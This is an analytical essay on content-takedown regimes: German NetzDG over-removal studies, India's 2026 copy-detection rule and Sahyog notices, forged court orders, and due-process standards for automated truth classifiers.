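A later study, The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024), collected 1,276,731 comments from 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden, 20 in each country. Over two weeks in the summer of 2023, 43,497 of them disappeared. Legal experts then judged whether the content of deleted comments had broken the law in the relevant country.

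| Country | Facebook: comments deleted | Facebook: lawful share of those | YouTube: comments deleted | YouTube: lawful share of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.58% | 99.7% | 11.46% | 98.9% |
| France | 1.19% | 92.1% | 7.23% | 87.5% |
| Sweden | 0.46% | 94.6% | 4.07% | 94.6% |

More than half of the deleted comments simply expressed opinions, without attacks or hate. The think tank suggested that platforms' fear of fines under the NetzDG could explain why such a high share of the comments deleted in Germany were lawful, and that removing too much may be a bigger problem than leaving unlawful content online.

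These numbers have several possible explanations. The platform, the page owner or the commenter could have deleted a comment, and the researchers couldn't tell which. A newspaper that deletes comments from its page doesn't face the €50 million fine, so the fine doesn't explain those deletions. The deleted comments also included spam, which is usually lawful but rarely wanted.

The comparison between countries is also mixed. On YouTube, a larger share of comments disappeared in Germany than in France or Sweden, as expected if the law caused over-removal. On Facebook, however, German comments disappeared only about half as often as French ones, though the NetzDG didn't apply in France. An earlier study of five Danish media pages on Facebook found that 6.2 percent of comments had disappeared, of which only 1.1 percent were illegal. The lawful share of the missing comments was therefore 98.9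 percent, the same as on YouTube in Germany, though the NetzDG didn't apply in Denmark either.

The study also cannot compare over-removal with under-removal, because the experts judged only comments that had disappeared. About 1.23 million comments stayed up. If even 0.3 percent of them were unlawful, that would be some 3,700 comments. In Germany, so few of the deleted comments were unlawful that the unlawful comments left up could easily outnumber those deleted. The comparison would require sampling the surviving comments as well.

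The platforms' own rules are the main obstacle to settling the dispute. YouTube based most of its NetzDG removals on its Community Guidelines and a little over 10,000 on German law. Meta reported that from April to September 2023 it had itself found between 88.8 and 94.8 percent of the content it acted on, so only a small part followed a complaint. On this evidence, private rules account for far more deletions than German law does.

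A law can also work through a platform's own rules. *Facts and Where to Find Them* observes that a company can avoid trouble with governments, without having to interpret the law, by prohibiting more than the law does. Keller describes global platforms that find a common denominator among many countries' laws and adopt it as voluntary policy. Every report would count a deletion under such a policy as private, even if the company had written the policy because of a fine. This may suit governments, because a court can review an order under the constitution but usually can't review a company's rules.

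Researchers could separate the two by comparing the posts a platform removed in Germany before and after October 2017 with those it removed elsewhere. The research on hate crimes mentioned earlier linked the law to fewer hateful posts, so the law probably had some effect. Researchers would need access to the deleted text to determine whether the lost posts also included many lawful ones.

### Unlawful posts that stay up

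Much unlawful content stays online, which seems at odds with the idea that platforms delete whenever they are in doubt. Most of the hateful tweets in the Twitter audit were still online after five months, although some of them may have been lawful. Under a voluntary European code on hate speech, expert organisations reported content they considered illegal, and platforms removed 28 percent of it in the first review and 59 percent in the second. HateAid (2020), a German group that supports victims of online abuse, complained that the big networks had built a parallel system from their own standards and algorithms and hardly felt bound by national law.

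This evidence counts against a crude version of the incentive argument, in which fear of the law makes platforms delete everything risky. The argument above covers only posts that someone has reported, where that person could follow up with a penalty. Most takedown laws impose no liability for posts that nobody has reported, and a platform gains little by searching for them. The last row of the first table shows this case, in which the platform acts only if it is 98 percent sure.

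Suppose a million posts include 3,000 unlawful ones. People report 2,000 posts, of which 600 are unlawful, and the platform deletes anything doubtful. It removes 540 of the reported unlawful posts and 700 of the 1,400 reported lawful ones, so 56 percent of its removals are wrong. Yet 2,460 of the 3,000 unlawful posts, or 82 percent, are still online. A free speech group could accurately report that most of the deleted posts were lawful, while a victims' group could just as accurately report that most of the unlawful posts were never removed.

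The European code is a slightly different case because the platforms had notice and still refused most of the first round. But the code was voluntary, and refusing carried no fine. The organisations and the platforms may also have applied different rules, so the figures measure how often they agreed, not how often either was right about the law.

A provider that saves money on staff can end up ignoring some valid complaints and obeying some invalid ones. In the Dutch test, one of the providers that eventually deleted Multatuli's essay had forgotten to remove it after the first complaint, and another had lost the complaint. If the page had contained something dangerous, it would have stayed up for days. A larger fine won't help a provider tell good complaints from bad ones unless it pays for staff who can.

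Truth classifiers could change this balance by finding posts that no user would have reported. In the example, 998,000 of the million posts drew no complaint, so the platform had little reason to touch them. If a government scans all of them and turns the classifier's flags into orders, the platform will delete flagged posts when in doubt, where before it would have ignored them. The state would reach many more of the 2,460 unlawful posts that way, but it would also expose to deletion lawful posts like the nurse's, which had been safe mainly because nobody had complained about them.

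## How one order becomes many removals: India in 2026

Even without a truth classifier, a government can get a platform to remove posts that nobody has complained about, by ordering it to take down one post and look for copies. Software then applies the decision about that post to every other post it treats as the same. This saves officials from writing the same order many times, but if the original decision was wrong, the software repeats the mistake for everyone who shared the post.

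India made this kind of search compulsory for large platforms in February 2026. Meta restricted 41,357 Facebook and Instagram items in India in the second half of 2025 and 5.44 million in the first half of 2026, according to *What is Modi’s automated takedown law* (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026). Meta attributes the increase to software that detects "100% identical copies" and says the number of legal requests doesn't explain it.

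### Exact copies and near copies

The strictest way to find copies is to compute a fingerprint from every byte of a file. Identical files have identical fingerprints, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different one. This method almost never matches two different pictures, but it is easy to evade by cropping a picture or sending it through an app that compresses it.

Similarity matching tolerates such changes. In one common version, the software shrinks a picture to a small grid of grey squares and records whether each square is brighter than its neighbour, producing a string of, say, 64 ones and zeros. Compressing the picture might flip two of them, and adding a caption might flip eight. The operator sets how many differences to allow, and this limit works like a classifier's threshold.

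Suppose the nurse had posted a photograph of the idle dialysis machines, and an official wrongly ordered its removal. The differences below are invented, and the software allows up to ten differences.

| What someone posts | Differences | Exact match | Similarity match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend reposts the same file | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| A newspaper uses the same file with a story quoting the nurse and the ministry | 0 | Yes | Yes |
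| A patient's family forwards a compressed copy | 2 | No | Yes |
| A comedian adds a caption mocking the minister | 8 | No | Yes |
| The health department stamps "FALSE" across it and publishes a correction | 9 | No | Yes |
| A colleague photographs the machines from the doorway | 27 | No | No |

Similarity matching catches the joke and even the government's own correction. Exact matching doesn't protect the newspaper either, because the software compares only the pictures, not the words around them.

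How much this matters depends on why the first post was unlawful. An image of child abuse is unlawful whatever its caption, so every copy is unlawful too, and similarity matching makes sense because offenders crop and re-save their files. Copies of a fake investment advert are nearly as easy to judge, except when a bank reproduces the advert as a warning. Falsehood is much harder to judge because it depends on what the person posting claims. For example, a photograph of an old flood is misleading when posted as news of today's flood but accurate in a history of the river.

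The number of mistakes can also grow much faster than the number of orders. Suppose officials issue N orders, of which a share e are mistaken, and the software finds k copies of each post. Let q be the share of copies of an unlawful post that are themselves lawful, because somebody is reporting on it or criticising it. Then

wrong removals = N × [e × (1 + k) + (1 − e) × k × q]

The first term counts the wrongly removed posts with all their copies, and the second counts lawful reuses of posts that officials were right to remove. Suppose officials issue 1,000 orders, 5 percent of them mistaken. Each post has 20 copies, and 4 percent of the copies of rightly removed posts are lawful reuses. The orders alone cause 50 wrong removals. Searching for copies raises the total to 1,810 out of 21,000 removals, or 8.6 percent. An agency that audited only its own orders would still find an error rate of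 5 percent.

The total also depends on which posts are removed by mistake. If the 50 wrongly removed posts were popular and had 200 copies each, 10,810 of 30,000 removals would be wrong, or 36 percent. People tend to share true reports about a public failure.

A fingerprint stays on the platform's list until somebody deletes it, so a mistaken order can also catch posts that people upload months later. To undo the mistake, the platform has to delete the fingerprint and restore the original and every copy.

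### Two legal routes to a removal

Indian officials have two ways to get a post taken down (Hindustan Times, *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained*, 2026). The older one is Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which allows the government to block content on specified grounds such as sovereignty and public order. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Shreya Singhal* in 2015, expressly because of its safeguards, including written reasons and an opportunity for the speaker to be heard (Sinha, *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*, 2026).

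The newer route uses Section 79, the safe harbour provision, which formally only sets the conditions for platforms to keep their legal protection. One condition is that they remove unlawful content after notice, and Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules sets out the procedure. In 2023 the government let central and state agencies, including the police, send notices about content that any law prohibits. The next year it opened the Sahyog portal for sending these notices to platforms.

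| | Section 69A | Section 79 and Rule 3(1)(d) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can act | The IT and broadcasting ministries | Courts, ministries and states, including senior police officers |
| Grounds | A short list, such as sovereignty and public order | Content that any law prohibits |
| Before removal | Written reasons and a chance to be heard | No hearing |
| Search for copies | No duty under the copy rule | Compulsory for large platforms |

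The government added some safeguards to the newer route on 15 November 2025. Digital India, the government's technology programme, says the changes were meant to make removals "transparent, proportionate and accountable". Each officer needs written authorisation, and a police officer who sends notices must hold at least the senior rank of Deputy Inspector General. These rules should prevent junior police from removing posts to please a superior. However, they apply only to the original order, and no officer has to review copies of the post.

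The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. The rules cut the time platforms have to comply with a notice from 36 hours to three, and the time they have to answer a user's complaint from fifteen days to seven. A platform that receives an order against the nurse's post at noon must act by three o'clock, but if she complains, it has a week to reply.

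It is unclear whether anyone at Meta reads the orders. *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer, 2026) cites reports that the company has connected its systems to Sahyog and processes requests without staff review. *Govt sought removal of 2.44 lakh URLs in five months* (Mishra, 2026) reports that the government's fact-check unit rejected claims of automated blocking and said Meta had asked for the connection in 2025, before the three-hour rule. Delivering requests faster doesn't prove that nobody reads them. Meta could settle the question by publishing how many requests it refused and how long it took to handle them.

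### What "exactly identical" covers

Rule 4(4) requires large social media platforms to search for copies. Until February, they had to "endeavour to deploy" technology to do this, but now they must deploy it. The rule covers depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, and any information "exactly identical" in content to something the platform has already removed under Rule 3(1)(d).

The rule uses the verb "identify", but Vengattil and Kalra, and also Sinha, describe a duty to find copies and remove or block them, which is how the rule seems to work in practice. A platform could in theory identify a copy, decide that it was a news report and leave it up, but it would be risking its safe harbour for a stranger's post. MeitY also clarified in the amendments that removing content with automated tools doesn't break the conditions of the safe harbour, but it offered no such reassurance to a platform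 that leaves a copy up after review. In the earlier formula, this lowers the platform's cost of a wrong removal but not its cost of a miss.

The rule also doesn't specify whether the whole post has to be identical or only the photograph. The newspaper's story about the nurse can stay up if the whole post has to match, because its words are different, but platforms would have to remove it if only the photograph has to match. The first reading protects more speech, but the second is plausible, because the amended rules elsewhere define a photograph by itself as a kind of "information". The comedian's captioned version isn't exactly identical under either reading, so a platform that uses similarity matching to catch it is doing more than the rule requires.

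Rule 4(4) refers only to removals under Rule 3(1)(d), so the duty to search for copies applies to orders made under a rule with fewer safeguards than Section 69A. To block a post under Section 69A, the government would have to give reasons and a hearing, and the block wouldn't trigger that duty.

The rule requires platforms to provide "appropriate human oversight" and periodically review their software tools for accuracy and bias, Vengattil and Kalra report. A proper review would produce the error rate that outsiders lack, but the February amendments didn't require anyone to publish it.

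### What the Indian figures count

| Source and period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, January to June 2025 | 28,000 | Items restricted in India under local law |
| Meta, July to December 2025 | 41,357 | The same |
| Meta, January to June 2026 | 5.44 million | The same, now with automated copy detection |
| Meta in Indonesia, January to June 2026 | 20.6 million | Items restricted there, over 20 million for alleged gambling offences |
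| Indian government, March to July 2026 | About 298,000 | Web addresses sent to all platforms for removal |
| Google, January to June 2026 | Over 65,000 | Items named in formal requests from India |
| X, January to June 2025 | 29,118 | Removal requests from Indian authorities |

None of these figures is an error rate. X reported complying with about nine in ten of the requests it received, but a platform could report that figure whether it obeyed only correct orders or obeyed orders without reading them. Meta's totals include accounts as well as posts, and exclude anything it removed under its own rules. A restricted post also remains visible abroad, but that does little for the nurse, whose readers live in Karnataka.

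The ratio of Meta's 5.44 million to the government's 298,000, about 18, is not a reliable estimate of removals per order, because the two figures cover different months and the government's includes every platform. The government's figure also differs from Iyer's, which is nearly 200,000 removal orders for the same five months, perhaps because one order can list several addresses. Meta's explanation does show that copies, rather than new orders, account for most of the increase.

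Indian officials have also estimated how rare unlawful content is. They calculated that Meta's roughly 600 million users in India produce 78,703 items every 68 seconds, of which one "may not be lawful", according to Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026). That is about 100 million items a day, and a prevalence of 0.0013 percent. The officials were explaining why people can't review everything by hand, but the estimate is also a reason not to scan everything with a classifier. At that prevalence, software that caught every unlawful item and wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of lawful items would flag about 79 lawful items for each unlawful one.

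The estimate of one unlawful item every 68 seconds also comes to only about 230,000 in six months, and Meta restricted nearly 24 times as many. The gap doesn't mean that most of the restrictions were wrong. Officials seem to have picked the figure to make a point, and it is probably far too low, since hateful posts alone made up 0.29 percent of tweets in the Twitter audit. Some of the restricted items may also have been online for years. Still, either unlawful posts are much more common than the government suggested or a great many of the restricted items were lawful.

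The volume is small enough for people to check. The government's 298,000 addresses come to about 1,950 a day. At half an hour each, 122 people working eight-hour shifts could examine them all, and several companies would share the work. Meta's restrictions averaged about 30,000 a day. Spending one minute on each, to see whether a copy was a repost or a news story, would take 63 people. A minute is enough to recognize a birthday greeting, though not to decide whether a claim is true. A real operation would need more people to cover nights and many languages.

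### Fraud or politics

The government says most takedowns targeted fraud, child abuse material and offences against women and children. If that is right, many of these removals protected people, and removing the copies quickly protected more of them.

But the claim covers only what the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, the home ministry body that set up Sahyog, flagged itself. State governments sent about 244,000 of the 298,000 addresses, or 82 percent, and the rest came from the centre and other central authorities. So even if everything the centre flagged was a scam or worse, we would not know whether the same was true of the large majority of orders, which came from states and their police forces.

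SFLC.in, the Software Freedom Law Center's Indian organisation, found that removals after the May protest were mostly political. By mid-October 2026, it had also logged more than 200 posts taken down in connection with later protests, in which demonstrators demanded the resignation of the Chief Election Commissioner. SFLC.in's *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026) lists journalists, opposition politicians and people sharing jokes among those affected. One restricted reel showed a woman clinging to a pole while police tried to detain her. According to Iyer, more than 11 million people had viewed it.

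A log like this can't show what a typical removal looks like, because critics are more likely than swindlers to tell a free speech group when their posts disappear. Two hundred posts are also less than a tenth of one percent of 298,000. But the log does show that officials or platforms restricted enough political posts to matter during a national dispute. The government's figures don't disprove this, because they don't cover the same orders.

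Someone could resolve the disagreement by reading a random sample of notices. Surya and Usmani describe unanswered requests for information about Sahyog notices, and only one of the Delhi police stations that received questions replied. They also report that, within hours, X restricted film critic Prashanth Rangaswamy's satirical post about a political party's position on redrawing constituencies. He at least learned that MeitY had requested the restriction. SFLC.in counted 24 blocking orders linked to the constituency bill alone.

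### How few of the orders concern truth

Very few of these removals can be traced to a finding that something was false. The official total isn't broken down by legal ground, and falsity alone isn't a ground for removal. The Bombay High Court struck down a rule that would have given force to the government fact-check unit's labels, so those labels don't oblige a platform to act.

The closest thing to enforcement against falsehood in these months was a request that MeitY made to platforms during the October protests. Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026) reports that the ministry asked for labels, added context and awareness campaigns, and reminded platforms that any action had to comply with the law. But the ministry also issues blocking orders, and in March it had proposed rules to strengthen platforms' compliance with its advisories,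 in MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026).

There is even less evidence about the role of classifiers. City police in Hyderabad and Nagpur use tools that flag posts, and officers then ask platforms to remove them, but the police have not published how many Sahyog notices began that way. The notices that Congress members received mention an automated system, which Meta says is the search for copies.

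The February amendments do require one kind of classifier. Before a user can publish on a large platform, the platform must ask whether the material is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label the material if it is synthetic. Companies whose tools generate such material must also try to prevent deceptive depictions of real people and events. The detectors classify files by how they were made, and the usual consequence is a label. If a detector mistook the nurse's photograph for a synthetic image, her post would stay up, but the label could lead readers to believe that the idle machines were invented. A platform breaches its legal duty if it knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic material, but the amendments set no penalty for wrongly labelling a real photograph.

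So the Indian figures are good evidence of how far a mistaken truth verdict could spread, but not of how many such verdicts there have been.

### The cases in court

Elon Musk's X challenged Sahyog in the Karnataka High Court. It argued that Section 79 grants no power to order removals, and that officials who want a post blocked must use Section 69A with its safeguards. X said the government had used Section 79 notices to build a parallel system of censorship without due process. On 24 September 2025, Justice M. Nagaprasanna rejected the petition in a 351-page judgment and called the portal "an instrument of public good", according to The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal*. X appealed, and the dispute was still going on in late November 2026.

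A reasonable argument for the result is that a notice under Section 79 doesn't formally compel anyone. A platform may refuse it and defend the post in court, where it would have no special protection but might well win. However, platforms hardly ever have a reason to do this for one user. The judgment also came before the three-hour deadline and the compulsory search for copies, so the court was assessing a slower system in which each notice reached fewer posts.

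The Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party, has challenged the copy rule. On 25 November 2026 its social media head, Manu Jain, petitioned the Delhi High Court against MeitY, the home ministry and Meta. He listed posts that Meta had made "unavailable in India" between 29 September and 23 November. They included a wedding invitation, birthday wishes between party workers, tributes to a former prime minister and material about a lecture at the University of Chicago (Jha, 2026, *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name*). Meta blocked the Chicago post and restored it the same day. It blocked others months after they were published. None of the notices cited a court order or a government direction.

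Jain alleges that Meta's software uses the name and photograph of the party's leader, Rahul Gandhi, as keywords. Jain's evidence is that the restricted posts have nothing else in common. But Youth Congress workers post pictures of Gandhi all the time, so almost any set of their restricted posts would share this feature. A better test would compare how often Meta restricted their posts with and without Gandhi, and check whether it also restricted his opponents' posts that used the same pictures.

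Copy detection could explain some of the cases even if no keyword was involved. If an official had ordered the removal of a post containing a standard party portrait of Gandhi, software that matched the portrait alone would catch every greeting card that used it, and Meta could truthfully call the portraits identical. This explanation is weaker for a photograph of somebody handing Gandhi a wedding invitation, which is unlikely to have appeared in an unlawful post. Whatever the cause, it is hard to see what these posts could be exact copies of. Meta could answer that by producing the removed item that each one matched.

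The problem extends beyond one party. Sinha reports that Instagram restricted the account of the well-known political cartoonist Satish Acharya from September to October, and took down reels by the legal news site LiveLaw about Supreme Court proceedings. LiveLaw had already filed its own challenge to Rule 4(4), and the Delhi High Court issued notice to the other side on 19 November, six days before the Youth Congress petition. Meta describes its system as an "unprecedented" technical effort that it is still refining. That is believable and suggests that some of the mistakes will stop, but in the meantime they harm the people whose posts are restricted.

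When the Youth Congress case came up on 3 December, Meta's lawyer told the judges that the dispute over the law was between the petitioner and the government. Biswas (2026) reports in *Meta opposes IYC plea in Delhi HC* that Meta also objected that the party hadn't first used the complaints procedure in the IT Rules. The court postponed the case to 18 January 2027. The government issued the rule and Meta chose the software, so each can say the other is responsible. Jain sued both, so they are at least parties to the same case.

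In a concession reported the day before that hearing, MeitY advised platforms to share government takedown notices with the affected users and to tell them what action the platform took and which law they had allegedly broken (Hindustan Times, *Tell users about takedown notices*, 2026). The advice doesn't cover orders under Section 69A, so it wouldn't necessarily help someone like Rangaswamy. It may not help people whose posts are copies either, because the notice names somebody else's post. Unless the platform passes on that notice too, the nurse's friend will learn only that software matched his post to something.

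### Orders that no court had made

All these rules assume that a genuine authority issued the order. In November 2026, Reuters' *Centre Issued 129 Website Takedown Directions Based On Fake HC Orders* (2026) revealed that India's telecom department had told internet providers to block 129 betting websites based on two fake high court orders. The directions came from the department, so neither Sahyog nor any matching system was involved.

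A supposed lawyer emailed the department the first forged order, in the name of the Rajasthan High Court, on a Sunday evening in July. Two days later the department told providers to block 34 sites. The second, in the name of the Allahabad High Court, arrived on 22 August and led to 95 more sites being blocked on 2 September. According to Daily Pioneer's *India blocked 129 betting sites on two forged high court orders*, it carried a seal and the kind of QR code used to verify genuine orders, but the code led to an unrelated web page. Neither order appeared in the courts' online records.

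Gambling is illegal in India, so the sites were probably unlawful whoever wrote the orders, and these may not have been false positives in the usual sense. But the check on the orders' authority failed, and it would have failed in the same way for a newspaper's site. The department had eleven days to scan the code on the second order. A platform that gets a forged order through a channel it trusts has three hours, and if it complies, its software may then look for copies. In a similar case involving speech, X told the Delhi High Court that notices in the name of the Delhi police, seeking to block the accounts of SFLC.in and another civil rights group, the Internet Freedom Foundation, were fake.

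The telecom department later said that ignoring a real court order could expose its top official to contempt proceedings, while obeying a fake one would wrongly block somebody's site, according to Free Press Journal's *India Plans Court Order Verification Mechanism After 129 Betting Websites Were Blocked*. Only the first mistake threatened the department itself. Ministries are now discussing a way to authenticate court orders before anyone acts on them. On 13 November the department told providers to restore the 95 sites from the second order. It gave no grounds, and the instruction didn't cover the 34 sites from the first order.

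## What due process asks of an automated verdict

A takedown order can be authentic and still be mistaken. Due process is meant to catch such mistakes through notice, reasons, a hearing, an impartial decision-maker and a burden of proof on the state. Courts developed these requirements for human officials, and each is harder to meet when the first verdict comes from software.

Due process duties bind the state, not companies. If a platform deletes the nurse's post under its own rules, she can usually rely only on her contract with the company. Most of the legal tests below are American and don't bind officials in India or Thailand, but they help clarify what a fair procedure would require.

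### Five duties

To be able to answer, the nurse has to receive a notice that tells her which sentence officials object to, what they compared it with, who decided, and under which law. Many Indian users get much less. *Bid to eliminate the messenger* (Singh, 2026) describes officials using Section 79 to make platforms take posts down with little transparency or legal recourse. The nurse also needs a way to confirm that a notice is genuine. X relied on its own investigation when it told the Delhi High Court that purported Delhi police notices were fake, according to Hindustan Times' *Notices purportedly issued at police’s behest for takedown of IFF, SFLC accounts* (2026). A nurse with no public profile couldn't count on a company to investigate for her.

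A reason has to be something the affected person can dispute. If an agency labels a nurse's post about broken machines false, the nurse can't dispute a score of 0.87, but can answer "The health department's register listed the machines as working on Monday" with a dated photograph. Whether an agency can give such a reason depends on its software. A model that compares posts with documents can show the passage it used. A classifier trained on labelled examples can't, and an official could accurately write only that the post resembles others that people labelled false. A language model can write a fluent explanation for any verdict, but the explanation may not describe what produced the verdict, so the official should check the source passage.

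The U.S. Supreme Court has described the basic requirement of due process as a chance to be heard "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner". This needn't involve a courtroom. It may mean a letter within a month for a benefit claim, but probably means a phone call within the hour for a post about what is happening in a ward today.

An impartial decider has no stake in the outcome. An official who reviews her own order fails that test, and so may one who reviews a post that embarrasses her minister. Too much trust in the classifier is harder to guard against. The American law professor Danielle Citron argues in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that hearing officers tend to presume computers are right. US courts wouldn't disqualify an officer for that, because they look for personal or financial ties to the parties.

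The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose officials look into 100 flagged posts and establish that 40 are false and 10 are true, but can't settle the other 50. If the state bears the burden, 40 posts come down, and if the speakers bear it, 90 do. When the state bears the burden, an official who gets "not enough evidence" from a claim checker has to leave the post up.

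### Rules hidden in software

Under American administrative law, an agency that acts against one person because of her circumstances owes her a hearing. When it makes a general rule, it does not owe anyone a hearing, but it must usually publish a draft and respond to public comments. Citron argues that automated systems make general rules and individual decisions at the same time, without the safeguards required for either.

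Citron's main example is a computer system that Colorado used to decide who qualified for benefits such as food stamps. Its programmers changed more than 900 rules while translating them into code, and the public couldn't see the changes. Citron describes a sixty-year-old woman who loses her flat, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal law would treat her as homeless, which can mean more food stamps, but the system doesn't. The caseworker may have entered the facts wrongly, the programmers may have excluded anyone who had stayed with relatives, or the result may have depended on whether she was recorded as a "beggar", a question that no federal or state policy required. The woman can't tell which of these happened, so she doesn't know whether to dispute the facts or the rule.

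A truth classifier has the same problem. An agency that sets a threshold of 0.8 and accepts only ministry press releases as evidence has made a rule about what people may say about ministries. An engineer or a vendor may have chosen both settings during installation, without public consultation. The official who hears the nurse's complaint considers only her post, so even if she wins, the agency will still check the next nurse's post against press releases alone.

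Citron also points out that agencies tend to correct false negatives but not false positives. If a terrorist gets past a no-fly list, officials may study and fix the software behind it, but they probably won't if the list stops a four-year-old. Similarly, an agency that adjusts its classifier after every missed rumour but never after a wrong flag will keep lowering the threshold for flagging, even if nobody decides to.

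Her remedies include records of each automated step, hearing officers who explain why they relied on the computer, and regular testing. These remedies are harder to apply to truth classifiers. Colorado's rules were written down, so an expert could compare the code with the law. A classifier trained on examples contains no written rule, and India has no legal definition of fake news to compare it with, so an auditor can only run the software on sample posts and examine the results.

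### What more procedure is worth

The usual American test for how much process the state owes comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge received disability benefits until officials decided, from medical reports and his written answers, that he had recovered. He argued that they owed him an oral hearing before they stopped the money. The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

1. the private interest at stake;
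2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost, partly because he could respond in writing before his benefits stopped and have a full hearing afterward, with back pay if he won. The Court also thought that medical reports were easy to judge on paper and that hearings for everyone would be expensive. But getting a decision through the later hearing took more than a year. Justice Brennan noted in dissent that the family had lost their house and furniture, and that Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

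The two sides disagreed about how often the officials were wrong. Claimants who appealed as far as a hearing won 58.6 percent of the time, but those wins were only 3.3 percent of all denials. The error rate, like a classifier's, depends on which total the mistakes are divided by.

To apply the test to speech, suppose the nurse posts about the idle dialysis machines three days before a state election, while the health minister is campaigning on the hospital's modernisation. Software flags the post, and an official can either order its removal at once or phone the ward first.

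The nurse and the voters have a strong interest in the post, but only for three days. The Court could ask Eldridge to wait because he would receive the missed benefits if he won, but restoring the post after the election would not help people who had already voted. The risk of error is also high, because the only evidence against the post is a register kept by the department the nurse is criticising. A phone call would probably settle the question. The government's interest is in avoiding the trouble of making the call and any harm that a false post would do in the meantime.

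Citron cites Judge Richard Posner, who described the test as minimising the combined cost of wrong decisions and procedure. Suppose a phone check costs 500 rupees of an official's time and catches two thirds of the wrong flags. If 30 percent of flags on such posts are wrong, the agency prevents one wrong removal for every five checks, at a cost of 2,500 rupees. If only 1 percent are wrong, preventing one takes 150 checks and costs 75,000 rupees. Hiding a true report about a hospital from voters probably does more than 2,500 rupees of harm, though people could disagree about whether it does 75,000 rupees of harm. An agency that doesn't know how often its software's flags are wrong can't make this calculation.

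The test sometimes favours quick removal. A post with the wrong polling date can keep people from voting, and the election authority can check the date against its own announcement in a minute. A hearing before removal would add almost nothing, so one afterward seems enough.

Citron objects that the test undervalues procedures that expose faults in software. Having an expert examine the classifier might cost five million rupees, far too much to spend on one post. But if the expert finds that the software always treats the register as correct, the agency can fix the fault once, and the fix applies to every later post about a hospital at almost no extra cost. A court that considers one case at a time counts the full expense but only a tiny part of the benefit.

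An agency that uses a classifier with a known error rate can predict roughly how many people it will wrongly flag. This weakens the argument that a wrong flag is an accident, for which the government owes compensation but not a hearing beforehand. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Parratt v. Taylor* (1981), after prison staff lost materials that a prisoner had ordered by mail. Citron answers that nobody could have foreseen that loss, whereas programming mistakes happen all the time, and her answer is even stronger when the error rate is known.

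### Making the censor go to court

Under *Mathews*, the person who has lost something often has to ask for the hearing, but the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) requires the censor to ask for it. Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a state board for approval. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* in Baltimore without submitting it, and the state convicted him, although it admitted that the board would have approved the film.

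The Court overturned the conviction and held that such a system is constitutional only with certain safeguards. The censor must prove that the Constitution doesn't protect the film. The censor must also either license the film or go to court within a short, fixed period, and the court must then rule promptly. Any ban in the meantime must be as brief as possible.

The Court's reasons apply well to online posts. A censor's job is to censor, so he may care less about free expression than a judge would. A cinema may have too little at stake in one film to pay for a long lawsuit, so in practice the censor's decision is final. Maryland's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case, though distributors presumably challenged only the decisions they expected to overturn. One of those cases took six months. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that 50 to 57 days was too long for a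 censor to take before going to court.

An Indian official who sends a notice under Section 79 doesn't have to go to court. Under a rule like Freedman's, the official could have the nurse's post paused for, say, 48 hours, but would then have to file a case with evidence about the machines or let the post return. The nurse wouldn't have to do anything. But if the election were two days away, an official who only wanted to hide the post until the vote could order the pause and never file.

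The comparison is limited, partly because Maryland wanted to see films before the public did, while takedown orders concern posts that people have already read. The board was also looking for obscenity, which American law doesn't protect. American law does protect many false statements, so an American official would have to prove more than falsity, such as fraud or defamation. Justices Douglas and Black thought no film censorship was acceptable, however quick.

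### The state as judge in its own cause

Even a careful official may not be impartial about a post that criticises the government. India's courts have considered this problem in a case about human fact-checkers. On 6 April 2023, MeitY amended the IT Rules to let a government fact-check unit identify posts about the central government's business as fake, false or misleading. A platform that kept hosting such posts risked losing its safe harbour. The unit would probably have consisted entirely of government appointees, according to Verfassungsblog's *Absolute Truths and Absolutist Control* (2024). The comedian Kunal Kamra challenged the amendment in the Bombay High Court four days later, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the IT Rules 2023*. The Editors Guild and other media groups also challenged it.

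The two judges disagreed on every aspect of the case in January 2024, according to the Bombay High Court's closing order in *Kunal Kamra v Union of India* (2024). Justice Patel (2024) would have struck the rule down. When the government argued that it was best placed to know the truth about its own affairs, he answered that this was equally true of every citizen, and that nobody should be able to decide such questions unilaterally. He also thought it strange that complaints about child abuse material had to go through a grievance procedure, while the unit's word was enough against a post about the government.

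Justice Gokhale (2024), in the same case, would have upheld the rule. She thought it unfair to assume that the unit was biased because the government had appointed it, and premature to strike down a rule for abuses that might never happen. Anyone who disagreed with the unit could go to court, and a judge would have the final word. On her reading, platforms would lose their safe harbour only over posts that the constitution already allows the state to restrict, and the rule didn't cover satire or opinion. That reading would make the rule much less dangerous, but a platform under time pressure would have to trust that other judges would agree with it.

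The government wanted to set up the unit while a third judge considered the case. It argued that a platform would only have to add a disclaimer to a flagged post (Chandurkar, 2024, *Kunal Kamra And Others Vs Union Of India And Others*). If so, a mistake would do less harm, because readers could still see the nurse's photograph. The challengers replied that the rule didn't provide for disclaimers and that a disclaimer would itself restrict speech. Justice Chandurkar declined to stop the government, which formally established the unit on 20 March 2024. The Supreme Court suspended it the next day.

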